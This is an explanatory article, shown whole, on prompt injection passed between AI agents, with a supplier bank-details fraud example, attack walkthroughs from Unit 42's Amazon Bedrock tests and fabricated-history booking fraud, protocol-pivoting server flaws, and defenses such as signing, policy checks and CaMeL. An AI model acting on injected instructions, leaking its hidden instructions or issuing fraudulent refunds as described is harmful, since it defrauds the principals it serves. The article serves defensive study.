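# Messages between AI agents as untrusted input: prompt injection, amplification and their mitigations

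## How agents exchange messages, and why text can act as an instruction

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act as well as write text. It might search a mailbox, query a database or make a payment. Some organisations run several agents that hand work to one another in ordinary written messages. An attacker can exploit this by planting text in an email or web page, which one agent reads and passes on in a message and another then treats as an instruction. One message can also trigger many more. Text from someone without authority that a model treats as an instruction is called prompt injection.

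*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes the usual agent loop. The agent receives a system message that sets out its role and tools, and then a task from a user. At each step the model writes some reasoning, picks a tool and supplies the arguments. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. This repeats until the task is complete.

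A model's context is everything it reads at a given step. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes how the context grows. It starts with only the system prompt, which the developer writes, and the software then appends the user's request and whatever the agent retrieves or generates. The model produces only text, but the software around it can turn some of that text into actions, such as a bank transfer, using the permissions the developer gave that agent. The person or organisation the agent acts for is its principal.

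### Orchestrators and meshes

In a common multi-agent design, one agent, the orchestrator, splits a task into parts, hands each part to a sub-agent and assembles the results. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how this call usually works. The parent agent sends the child a single free-text message and gets text back, much as it would call any other tool. The sub-agents need not be told that the others exist. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) built such a system as a test bed for analysing financial filings, with an orchestrator over five specialists for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output.

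A multi-agent mesh is a group of agents that can send messages to one another, directly or through a shared hub, without needing a central agent. The software company Solace sells one that uses a hub. Solace's *The Event-Driven Mesh* describes the product's design, in which agents never call each other directly. Each agent publishes its messages to named topics on a broker (a server that passes messages on), and the broker delivers them to the components that have subscribed to those topics. The sender does not need to know where the receiver runs or how many copies of it there are.

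An orchestrator is the obvious place to put checks because the work passes through that single point, but this also makes it an obvious target. More than half of the fourteen types of attack that Paul and Nandy tried were aimed at the orchestrator. In a mesh, there may be no agent that sees the whole exchange. If each of n agents can write to every other, there are n(n − 1) one-way links, which makes 12 for four agents and 380 for twenty. Each link is a trust boundary, a point where data passes between parts of a system that should not automatically trust each other.

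### What the protocols carry

Two open protocols standardise this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for the separate connector that each new data source had needed. An MCP request is short and structured. The sample in the July release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026) names a tool, "search", and gives one argument, the search term.

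Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, connects one agent to another. Ghumare (2026) reduces it to four objects in *A2A v1.0*. An agent card describes what an agent can do and how to reach it. A task is a unit of work with an ID and a state, a message consists of text, files or structured data, and an artifact is what the task produced. The calling agent cannot see the other agent's tools, memory or plan. A2A and MCP often work together. In an example from the A2A Project's *A2A and MCP*, a mechanic agent in a car repair shop operates the lift through MCP and asks a parts supplier's agent about stock through A2A.

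A program can check the named fields of a tool call against a list of permitted values. Free prose between agents is much harder to check, and some of it is supposed to contain instructions. Google's *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* lists user instructions among the things agents may send each other, along with context, replies and artifacts. A receiving agent cannot simply refuse every message that contains an instruction, because the protocol is meant for delegating work.

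Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, each message has a role, either "user" or "agent", but the role does not show whether a person with the right to give orders wrote the message. Google Cloud's *Role* page defines "user" as communication from the client to the server. An agent that delegates work to another agent therefore writes under the label "user", as the sample client in Ghumare's guide does, even if no person has seen the message.

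### What happens when a message arrives

When an agent receives a message, the software adds the text to the model's context, alongside the system prompt and the user's task. It then converts the whole context into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Special markers in the sequence show where each part begins and what role it has. Hofer and colleagues point out that only these markers distinguish the developer's instructions from a user's request or a tool's output. The model has no separate channel for instructions and processes every part by the same mechanism.

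Developers train models to rank the roles. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), system prompts are meant to outrank user messages, and tool output should inform the model but never command it. The paper uses five standard roles: system, user, the model's own reasoning, its reply, and tool output. None of these means "another agent", so whoever builds the receiving agent has to assign the message to an existing role. A builder who copies A2A's label unchanged gives the sending agent the authority of a user.

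The markers are a weak signal. Ye and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to estimate from a model's internal activations which role it assigns to each token. They trained the probes on identical web text wrapped in each of the five role markers, so that the probes would learn only the effect of the markers. They then tested the probes on a short conversation about gardening. When passages of the model's own reasoning were correctly marked, the probes gave them an average probability of 85 per cent of being reasoning. The average was 83 per cent with every marker removed, and 85 per cent with the whole conversation inside user markers, so the style of the text had outweighed its label.

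Attacks also succeeded more often when this confusion was greater. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the probes measured least confusion to 70 per cent where they measured most. Probes need access to a model's internals, which outside researchers do not have for the leading commercial systems, so it is unclear how far the measurement applies to them. Not every injection works. In one of the team's experiments, a plain fake command on a web page succeeded at most 2 per cent of the time against all but one of the models.

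For decades attackers have typed database commands into web forms, an attack known as SQL injection. Programmers can reliably prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database engine never runs the data as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and at that level there is no distinction between data and instructions. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly calls the problem architectural and says a better system prompt cannot fix it.

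Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the model's user input box. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts them in something the agent will retrieve, such as a web page, a document or an email, without interacting with the system. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it.

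The damage depends on what the agent can do. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone without its authority tricks into using that authority on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises builders to assume that the trick will sometimes work and to limit what it can achieve.

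### The payments example

Suppose a company runs four agents in a mesh, where any agent may message any other. The mail agent reads suppliers' emails, the invoice agent extracts the amounts due, the payments agent can send money, and the reporting agent writes to staff. All four have the same principal, the company. A fraudster posing as a regular supplier emails the company to say that the supplier's bank details have changed and that the company should pay future invoices into the new account.

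The mail agent fetches the email with its mailbox tool, and the text enters its context as tool output. It then writes to the invoice agent. The mail agent may have followed the fraudster's instruction or only summarised the email, which is its job, but in either case its message can say that the supplier has a new account. The invoice agent matches the new account number to an outstanding invoice and sends the payments agent a request with a name, an amount and an account. The payments agent has a standing task from the finance staff to pay invoices as they fall due, and this request looks like all the others, so it sends the money. The reporting agent then tells staff that the supplier's details are up to date, which makes the change look settled.

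The payments agent never reads email, and the system's designer may have counted on that as a protection. But the agent's context includes what the invoice agent writes, which depends on what the mail agent wrote, which depends on the email. Content from the mail agent reaches the payments agent in only two hops, where a hop is one passage of a message or its content from one agent to the next. The false claim survives both hops, but the rewriting can remove the sign of where it came from, so that an outsider's claim reaches the payments agent as a routine request from one of the company's own agents. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general effect, in which injected messages between agents can make malicious instructions look like legitimate tasks.

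By the time a message reaches the last agent, it may no longer contain an illegitimate instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* distinguishes attacks that inject commands from attacks that inject false data, and the fraudster's email can begin as a command and end as false data, a wrong number in the account number field. False data is enough for the attack to work because users leave so many decisions to the agent. *ARGUS* (2026) gives the choice of which bill to pay as an example of a decision that an agent must often make from its context, and it includes messages from other agents among the places where that context can be corrupted.

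The payments agent is the confused deputy here, because it has the right to move the company's money and the fraudster does not. David C quotes a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes information from some party should drop to that party's privileges. By this rule, the payments agent should lose the power to make payments as soon as the email's content reaches it. But the invoice agent's message contains nothing the software could use to detect that this has happened.

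Paul and Nandy measured how often similar messages get through. Injections in messages between agents succeeded in 31 per cent of attempts, and those in tool output succeeded in 43 per cent. These figures are high for present purposes, because the models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) are now old, and because the researchers reworked failed attacks and reported the worst result among the three models. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, saw less spread with a small Llama 3 model. In one case, an agent in their group chat gave away a secret, but the other two agents did not repeat it. They ran each test only three to five times, so the evidence is thin, but it is a reason not to assume that bad text always spreads.

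People who build such systems can use four defenses, alone or in combination. They can put each message through the same full policy evaluation that an outside request must pass before the agent acts on it. They can verify senders and trust messages from agents that have proved their identity. They can rely on models trained not to follow manipulative text, whatever its source. Or they can limit the network by fixing which agents may write to which, capping how many messages each may send, and logging every message.

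## The case for checking every agent message like outside input

An agent's message can contain anything the agent has read. This is how a stranger's claim reached the payments agent as a request from the invoice agent. Anyone who would check a stranger's email before making a payment based on it has the same reason to check the invoice agent's request.

The argument can be put as a rule about guarantees. Rank each of an agent's inputs by how far the company can vouch for it, with the system prompt at the top, requests from staff below it and email from strangers at the bottom. Any of these inputs may have shaped any part of the output. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger on this point: once a system's designers include untrusted data in a query to a model, that data influences the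 output. The company can therefore vouch for the output no further than for the worst thing that went into it:

trust(output) ≤ min(trust(input 1), …, trust(input n))

The rule applies even though most of the mail agent's summaries will be accurate and bad text does not always spread, because the payments agent cannot tell which summaries it can count on. It also applies at every hop, since the mail agent's output is the invoice agent's input. Only a check outside the models can raise the ranking again, such as a program finding the account number in the company's supplier register.

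A message from an agent inside the company's network still needs checking, because the agent's location does not show who wanted the action. Yet designers often build agents to trust collaborating agents by default, according to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team. Its work on "agent session smuggling" describes a malicious agent that exploits this trust over a whole conversation and adapts as it goes, which a planted document cannot do. Unit 42 found no flaw in the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol itself.

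A flaw in the public code repository of Google's Agent Development Kit, found by the security company Pillar Security, shows how trusting agent messages by default can go wrong. RBC-Ukraine's *Експерти б'ють на сполох*, citing The Register, reports that an attacker could use prompt injection to make a low-privilege public bot write a tag that summons a high-privilege one. Because the public bot's account was listed as a project collaborator, the system would treat the tag as a developer's request. The account was genuine, but the system didn't check whether that bot was allowed to instruct the other. The second bot would then act with its own permissions, which included reading access tokens. Google fixed the flaw but declined to pay a bounty, on the grounds that an attacker would still need some social engineering and a human maintainer's final approval.

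A filter at the outer edge of the network is not enough. It checks the fraudster's email, which may read like any other notice of new bank details, but it never checks the mail agent's message to the invoice agent, because the mail agent writes that message inside the network.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, gave messages between agents their own entry in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP's announcement of the list (2025) summarizes the entry, ASI07 "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication", as "Spoofed inter-agent messages misdirected entire clusters". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* also says the entry covers unauthenticated or unprotected messages that allow spoofing, which means forging the sender. In the payments example, every sender is who it claims to be, so a defense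 against spoofing alone would not stop the fraud. Two other entries fit the example better: ASI01, in which malicious content alters an agent's objectives or decisions, and ASI08, in which false signals cascade through automated pipelines.

It is less clear how often this happens outside laboratories. OWASP presented its ten risks as problems that early adopters had experienced, but a practitioner at the security company Sophos wrote in a sponsored SC Media article that the most widely cited examples are still research demonstrations. The article also cites a Google study of public web pages that found a 32 per cent rise in malicious injection attempts between November 2025 and February 2026.

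### The steps of a full policy evaluation

Full policy evaluation, the set of checks that an outside request must pass before an agent acts on it, has seven steps. Ordinary code around the model performs most of the checking.

1. Identify the sender. The software works out which agent sent the message from a credential, never from a name in the text, and drops messages from unknown senders.

2. Parse the message into a fixed schema, which is a list of named fields with a type and a permitted range for each. A payment request might have a supplier ID, an invoice number, an amount and an account number. Whatever fits no field goes into a free-text field, which the receiving model may read as information. The software never executes anything from that field, although the model may still be swayed by it, which is one reason for the later steps.

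3. Establish whose authority the request carries. The sender's identity does not settle this, because the invoice agent may be acting on a standing order from the finance staff or on a line in a stranger's email. The message should cite the task that a principal set, and the software should look that task up in its own records.

4. Test the proposed action and its arguments in code outside the model. The code compares the amount with a limit, for instance, and the account number with a register. It has to repeat the test whenever the receiving model proposes a tool call, since the model may ask for something that the message never mentioned.

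5. Screen the text. A classifier looks for wording typical of injection attempts.

6. Mark what derives from untrusted sources. If the sender has read an outside email during the task, its message carries a mark, and so does everything the receiver writes after reading it. Security engineers call this taint tracking. The marks spread quickly, because nobody can say which words in a model's context shaped its output.

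7. Allow the action, refuse it, or ask a human.

The third and fourth steps need a rule for deciding what counts as authorised. Let P be the set of actions that the principal has the right to take, D the set that the principal delegated for this task, and R the set that the receiving agent has the right to carry out. The software permits an action a only if all three sets contain it:

a ∈ P ∩ D ∩ R

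If a task passes through several agents, D is the intersection of all the delegations along the way, so authority can shrink at each hop but never grow. Without P, a junior employee could get a payment made by asking an agent that has access to the bank. Without D, an agent given a small task could use its full powers, and without R, a finance director's request could make the reporting agent move money. A system that tests only R is open to the confused-deputy problem, because the bank's software accepts a valid credential without checking who requested the transfer.

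### The bank-details email with and without the checks

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. The finance staff may pay any supplier and may change a supplier's details. They have given the payments agent the standing task of paying invoices of up to £10,000 as they fall due, into the account listed in the supplier register. The agent's bank credential allows any transfer up to £50,000. Two hops after the fraudster's email arrives, the payments agent receives a request to send £8,400 to a new account.

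Without the checks the money goes. The amount is below £50,000 and the credential is valid, so the bank has no reason to object.

With the checks in place, the message still passes most of the steps. The invoice agent is the true sender, the account number has the right number of digits, and the finance staff's standing task exists. The message probably passes the text screen as well, since real suppliers also send polite notices when they change banks. The request fails at the action test, where the code compares the account number with the one in the register and they don't match. Paying this account lies within P and R but outside D. The mark on the message shows that the new number came from an outside email, so the software holds the payment and asks a member of staff, who rings the supplier on the phone number already on file.

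The code would have stopped the payment in the same way if the invoice agent had misread a digit, because no step in this chain had to detect fraud.

The protection depends on who can write to the register. If the mail agent can update suppliers' details by itself, the fraudulent number will already be in the register when the payments agent's software checks it, and the two numbers will match. A change to the register therefore needs the same evaluation as a payment, and only staff should be allowed to make one.

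These rules still miss some frauds. If a dishonest supplier bills £8,400 for goods that never arrived and asks for payment to its usual account, the request passes every rule above unless the code also looks for a delivery record. The reporting agent's message to staff is harder to check because it moves no money and calls no dangerous tool, which leaves code little to test, but it can still mislead whoever reads it.

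### Checks on text and checks on actions

The text screen and the action test fail in different ways. A text screen checks wording, which an attacker can change until the message passes. The SC Media article cites tests by Nasr and colleagues in which human attackers got past all twelve of the prompt injection defenses tested. The article concludes that only tests with adaptive attackers, who adjust to the defense, are useful to a buyer.

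Screening text can also prevent an agent from finishing legitimate work. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology compared defenses on a small model, Qwen3-4B. One defense, the detection tool PromptGuard, discards any email or document it flags, including the data the agent needs from it. Under one attack, PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than the researchers' own method, but the agent finished the user's task only 16.19 per cent of the time. At the company in the example, a filter like this would block the fraudulent instruction but also discard any genuine invoice in the same email.

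The researchers' own method trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. This is a better test than whether the text looks suspicious, but it still depends on the model's judgment, and attackers who kept revising their injections over about 250 tries sometimes got through.

If code checks an action before it runs, an attacker cannot get past the check by persuading a model. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) illustrates this with an invented travel-booking system called Varda, in which a main agent delegates to sub-agents and to separate servers for flights, payments and email. The attacker inserts fabricated tool results and fake assistant messages into the conversation history. The model takes the history as true, skips the step that confirms payment, and books a flight that nobody has paid for. Amit proposes that the booking tool itself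 look up the transaction ID in the database, where it will be missing however convincing the faked history is. Because Varda is fictional, the example shows how the defense works but not how often the attack would succeed.

The SC Media article extends this idea with what it calls sealed tool endpoints. A separate process holds the password or key, builds the network request from a fixed schema and contacts only addresses on an approved list. The agent chooses the tool and fills in the parameters, but it cannot change the address or read the key. The article's author found no single project that ships all of this.

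Action tests also have a weakness, because somebody must write the rules, and a company with a hundred tools needs rules for all of them. It is easy to code a check that an account matches the register, but hard to code one that a refund is reasonable. Text screens are still worth having because they catch crude attacks with little effort and can check messages like the reporting agent's, where there is no action to test.

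### Designs that keep the plan apart from the data

A more thorough approach keeps untrusted text from ever reaching the model that decides what to do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes six such designs. In one of them, plan-then-execute, the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. The data can later fill in a value but cannot add a step. Another design, the Dual LLM pattern, comes from the programmer Simon Willison. A privileged model plans and calls tools without seeing untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Ordinary code stores the quarantined model's results in variables that the privileged model can refer to by name but cannot read.

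CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, adds a policy check to this division. One model turns the user's request into a short program, and a quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text as the program needs them. The software that runs the program records where each value came from. Before every tool call, a policy engine outside the models checks whether the call is allowed with those values.

In the payments example, the program might read the invoice, extract the amount and the account number, and make the payment. The fraudster's email cannot add a second transfer, because the program was complete before the email was opened. The email can still supply a false account number, so the company also needs a policy that accepts account numbers only from the register. CaMeL makes such a policy practical because it tracks individual values, whereas a mark on a model's whole context soon covers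 everything the model writes.

These designs make agents less flexible. An agent that commits to its plan in advance cannot adjust it in response to what it finds, so it cannot do much of what people want agents for, such as debugging software, where each step depends on the last result. The designs are also harder to apply to messages between agents, because a delegated task is both data and instruction. Some model with the power to plan has to read it, unless the sender can express the task entirely in fixed fields. SC Media reports that no production-grade version of CaMeL exists, that no mainstream agent product, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot Agent, has adopted such a design, and that companies' pilot projects have failed when their builders constrained the agents too tightly.

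A simpler option is the Agents Rule of Two, which the same article describes. An agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems, or it can change things in the outside world. The payments agent has the last two, since it reaches the bank and moves money. It never reads email, but if messages from the mail and invoice agents count as untrusted input, it has all three. A designer who exempts internal messages will therefore approve a system that breaks the rule.

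### Unit 42's tests on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock Agents is a commercial service for building agents and grouping them under a supervisor. Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes attacks on a sample application from Amazon's training material, in which a supervisor directs three agents that forecast energy use, advise on solar panels and manage peak loads. The researchers acted as a legitimate user with access only to the chat window. They ran all the agents on Amazon's Nova Premier model with the default prompt templates and left Bedrock's protective features switched off.

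The attacker first found out whether a supervisor handled every request or a router sent simple ones straight to a specialist. Next, the attacker got the supervisor to describe the specialists, although its template included an instruction not to disclose them. The attacker then had the supervisor pass text unaltered to a chosen agent, and finally made that agent act on it. The agents revealed paraphrases of their instructions and detailed descriptions of their tools. In the most serious result, the solar-panel agent used its ticketing tool, meant for faults that the application cannot resolve automatically, to file a fraudulent ticket granting the attacker a refund and free credits. The tool's log showed that the call contained exactly what the attacker had supplied.

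Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. When the researchers switched on Bedrock's built-in guardrail against prompt attacks, it stopped every attack they had demonstrated. This is good evidence that a text check is worth enabling, but weaker evidence that it is enough, because Unit 42 does not describe any attempt to rework the attacks to get past the guardrail. The tests also do not separate the value of checking internal messages from the value of checking the chat window, where all the malicious text came in.

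The fraudulent ticket is still a clear example of what the authority rule would catch. The solar-panel agent had the right to file tickets, so the action was within R, but a customer has no right to award himself a refund, so it was outside P. Code that checked the request against the customer's rights would have rejected it whatever the wording. Unit 42 similarly advises developers to state the acceptable inputs in the prompt, enforce them again inside the tool with schemas, type checks and lists of permitted values, and give each agent only the tools its role requires.

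### Protocol pivoting

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, has reported several flaws in the servers that connect agents to tools through MCP. He calls the attack that exploits them protocol pivoting. The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* describes an agent that picks up a malicious instruction from some content and passes it on as a routine task. The next agent carries it out because it trusts requests from inside the system, although it might have refused the same request from the attacker directly. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft Mohiuddin submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, attributes part of the problem to the protocol, whose specification sets no binding security requirements.

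Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that five organisations have fixed server-side request forgery flaws after reports from Mohiuddin. They are Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. In this type of flaw, a server takes a web address from an agent and sends a request to it without checking where the address really leads, so whoever steers the agent can reach internal systems that are closed to outsiders.

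Google's case is the best documented. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, covers versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of Google's MCP Toolbox. The toolbox cleaned the parameters that users supplied, but its web request component followed redirects without restriction and never checked the IP address it finally contacted, so an acceptable-looking path could lead to a forbidden destination. OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) rates the flaw 8.0 out of 10, or high. Google's fix, as Stanciuc describes it, checks the destination against lists of allowed and blocked addresses, and guards against a domain name being switched to a different address after the check.

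Mohiuddin reports that one tool on a JPMorgan server checked web domains against a list of permitted ones, while another tool on the same server fetched any address it was given. He says JPMorgan adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, and he rates the finding as medium. He also says that five US federal servers, including one for veterans' claims, still have open findings. A related flaw in a tool from the security company Rapid7 scored only 2.7 out of 10, according to the Russian report, and Rapid7 fixed it in September.

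Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec objects, in the same report, that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection. He has a point, since the attack fits the usual definition and request forgery is a familiar flaw in web software. Mohiuddin has a stronger case that the mistake recurs widely. In May he predicted that teams that shared no code or owner would all make it, and by October a cloud company, a bank and a national government had each fixed an instance.

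Google and Weaviate both restricted, in code, where a request could go, and neither fix depends on recognising a malicious instruction. These cases strongly support checking actions at the tool. They are weaker evidence that agents are corrupting one another in practice, because a server that fetches any address is unsafe whether the address came from another agent, a web page or a user.

### Delegating to an agent that checks everything

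One objection is that nobody can delegate to an agent that re-examines every request. People build groups of agents so that one can rely on another's work, and a payments agent that checked each invoice from scratch would make the invoice agent pointless.

Checking a message limits what it can cause, and within that limit the receiver can act without doubting everything the message says. For example, the payments agent can pay £8,400 into an account the company has used for years without verifying that the invoice agent read the invoice correctly. Code can confirm that the amount is under the limit and the account is in the register, without involving a person. If 1,000 invoices arrive in a month and 15 of them name a new account, staff make 15 telephone calls and the other 985 payments are unaffected. Many messages require only a summary or an answer, and the receiver can use their content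 freely as long as it keeps the content's mark attached.

An agent doesn't have to refuse a request that fails the test. The payments agent can prepare the transfer without sending it, or hold the disputed invoice and pay the supplier's others. Checks add some delay and will sometimes stop a legitimate request, and a company that sets its limits too low will give its staff too many requests to approve.

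Confident, polished explanations from agents have misled people into approving harmful actions, a weakness in the human step that OWASP lists as ASI09. If the approval screen shows the payments agent's explanation of why the supplier's details changed, the fraudster's story reaches the last person who could stop the payment. Code should instead fill in the screen with the old account number, the new one and the email that the new one came from.

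## The case for trusting agents whose identity is verified

Some messages between agents have to carry authority. If a payments agent ignored who was asking, the finance staff could not tell it to pay anything, because it would treat their instructions like anyone else's. Companies already rely on this kind of trust among people. An accounts clerk doesn't ask for proof when the finance director emails a list of invoices to settle, provided the email really comes from the director.

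Supporters of verified identity want the same arrangement among agents. Each agent proves who it is, the company decides in advance what each may ask for, and the receiver acts on a request from a known agent without rechecking its content. This avoids much of the disruption that checking content can cause. Under one attack, the filter PromptGuard left an agent finishing only about one task in six.

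Proponents' best argument is that forging a sender is easy. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* reports that agents often establish identity through role descriptions and the course of the conversation, both of which an attacker can imitate in text. An agent may trust a message just because it claims to come from the finance director's assistant. LevelBlue's *agent in the middle* describes a related trick with A2A's agent cards. A host agent reads the cards to decide which agent gets a task, so a rogue agent can attract work by lying on its own card.

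Few systems guard against forgery. The 2025 AI Agent Index, cited in *HDP* (2026), found that only one of 30 deployed agent systems, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that A2A lets developers sign agent cards but defines no such protection for messages.

### How signatures and provenance records work

To sign messages, an agent's software holds a pair of keys, which are long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. The software computes a signature s from the private key and the message m, and anyone with the public key can check it:

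s = Sign(private key, m)

Verify(public key, m, s) = valid or invalid

The signature check rejects a message if anyone changed it after signing or signed it with a different key. Chen and colleagues altered signed messages by one byte 900 times and tried another agent's key 600 times, and the check rejected every message. The private key has to stay in the surrounding software, where no model can read it, because an attacker could talk a model into revealing it. The signed text should also include a task number and a one-time value, or an attacker could copy a genuine payment request and send it again.

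Many companies already use mutual TLS, in which the services at both ends of a connection prove their identity to each other. That protection ends at each hop, whereas a signature stays with the message through relays, queues and logs.

A provenance record adds the message's history. In the version that Paul and Nandy tested, it names the agent that wrote the message, the task behind it and the earlier contributors. The invoice agent's request would then arrive with a note that the mail agent had supplied part of it. If each agent signs its own entry together with a hash (a short fingerprint) of the previous entry, nobody can later remove the mail agent from the chain without breaking it. HDP applies signed records to tasks that people delegate, so that a fabricated step can be detected. *HDP* states that the protocol supports accountability and does not prevent prompt injection.

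Signing is very effective against tampering in transit. Chen and colleagues built a chain in which an orchestrator reads a user's request, lists the mandatory requirements and sends the list to two workers and to a merger, which makes the final decision. Code then checks the decision against the list. In one test, a relay altered a requirement on the way, for instance by relaxing a limit. With the small open model Qwen3-8B and an unsigned list, 79.2 per cent of 48 runs ended in a decision that broke the user's requirements, because the code checked it against the forged list. With a signed list, no run ended in such a decision, but none completed the user's task either, because the software rejected the altered list and stopped.

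### Registries and trust scores

A valid signature only ties a message to a key, so somebody has to record which key belongs to which agent and what that agent may do. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), a draft specification, keeps these records in a registry. Before two agents work together, one sends the other a random number that expires after 30 seconds, and the other signs it. The software checks that the registry lists the agent as active, verifies the signature against the registered key, and looks up the agent's trust score and permitted capabilities. It ignores any score an agent reports for itself.

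Scores run from 0 to 1,000 in five tiers. An agent is untrusted below 300, probationary from 300, standard from 500, trusted from 700 and a verified partner from 900. A new agent starts at 500, below the default trust threshold of 700, so it cannot participate fully until its score rises. Policy compliance and security each make up 25 per cent of the score, output quality 20 per cent, and collaboration and efficient use of resources 15 per cent each.

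An average like this can hide a serious problem. Suppose each component uses the same scale and an agent scores 900 on each. If its security score drops to 200, its total falls only to 725, and it stays in the trusted tier.

The registry can also hold endorsements, in which one party vouches for another agent's abilities, integrity or compliance with rules. An endorsement's value depends on who gives it and whether it is genuine. Microsoft's draft does not yet include signatures for endorsements, and it advises users to treat endorsements as information, not proof.

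Microsoft also rules out inherited trust. If agent A trusts B and B trusts C, A still needs its own handshake with C. This is sensible, but it only governs which agents can connect. Harmful content can still pass through an approved connection, as the fraudster's email did in the payments example. The software can also reuse a successful handshake for 15 minutes by default, so an agent that reads a fraudulent email a minute after passing may still be treated as verified.

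### Signed limits on delegation

AgentROA attaches a list of permitted actions to the identity. Michalak (2026), in *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)*, takes the idea from internet routing, where signed statements record which network may announce a route to a given block of addresses. At the start of a session, the company signs an "envelope" that lists the tools the agent may call, an expiry time and, optionally, a spending ceiling. An agent that delegates part of its task signs a further statement, which contains a hash of the previous one and may not widen it. If C(n) is the set of permitted tools after n delegations and B(n) the spending ceiling, then:

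C(n) ⊆ C(n−1) and B(n) ≤ B(n−1)

This cryptographically encodes the shrinking authority of a full policy evaluation. A gateway runs in a separate process that the agents cannot influence. It verifies the whole chain before forwarding a tool call, and signs a receipt for each decision, whether it permits or refuses the call.

Michalak argues that the gateway blocks any call outside the envelope, however sophisticated the injection. That holds as long as every call passes through the gateway, but the gateway doesn't stop fraud that stays inside the envelope. It compares the requested tool's name with the permitted list, and the receipt records only a hash of the inputs. A payment to the fraudster's account uses the same tool as any other payment, so the gateway would let it through and produce a valid receipt.

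AgentROA is one person's proposal. Michalak's draft never acquired formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, and it expired in October 2026.

### Paul and Nandy's experiment

The most favourable numbers for signing come from a six-agent test bed that Paul and Nandy presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Of their 14 types of attack, three came through the user's input, four through tool output and four through messages between agents, while three manipulated how the orchestrator coordinates the other agents.

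The 50 payloads for each type started from attacks that two security researchers wrote by hand. An attack succeeded if an agent acted outside its permitted scope. The reported success rates are the highest among the three older models used. Four of the six agents failed at least once when only system prompts protected them.

Paul and Nandy then added four defenses, singly and together:

- Signing gives every message a signature and a provenance record, and receivers quarantine unsigned messages.
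- Boundary sanitisation checks each message entering or leaving an agent against a schema, runs a classifier that looks for instructions, and caps the length.
- Role-based tool access gives each agent credentials only for the tools its role needs.
- Anomaly detection compares the traffic between agents with a map of expected message flows.

The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded under each. The last column is an average over the 14 types, calculated here from the group figures.

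| Defense | User input (3 types) | Tool output (4 types) | Between agents (4 types) | Orchestrator (3 types) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts only | 19 | 43 | 31 | 28 | 31.2 |
| Signing | 19 | 43 | 2.8 | 18 | 21.0 |
| Boundary sanitisation | 8.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 22 | 18.1 |
| Role-based tool access | 19 | 34 | 31 | 16 | 26.1 |
| Anomaly detection | 14 | 38 | 24 | 4.5 | 21.7 |
| All four | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

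At face value, these results clearly favour verifying identity when agents write to one another. Signing cut successful injections in messages between agents by 91 per cent, while sanitisation had no effect on them. Sanitisation worked better on tool output, where it cut successful injections by 78 per cent, and it had the lowest average injection success rate of any single defense. Role-based access stopped every attempt at privilege escalation that Paul and Nandy observed, and anomaly detection caught 84 per cent of attacks on the orchestrator's coordination.

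The defenses cost little time. Signing adds 3 milliseconds per message and sanitisation 12, which comes to 225 milliseconds for a workflow of 15 messages that otherwise takes 4.8 seconds, an increase of 4.7 per cent. False alarms are a bigger burden. The sanitiser's classifier wrongly flags 2.3 per cent of what it checks. If that rate applies to each message and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 15 messages is:

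1 − (1 − 0.023)^15 ≈ 0.30

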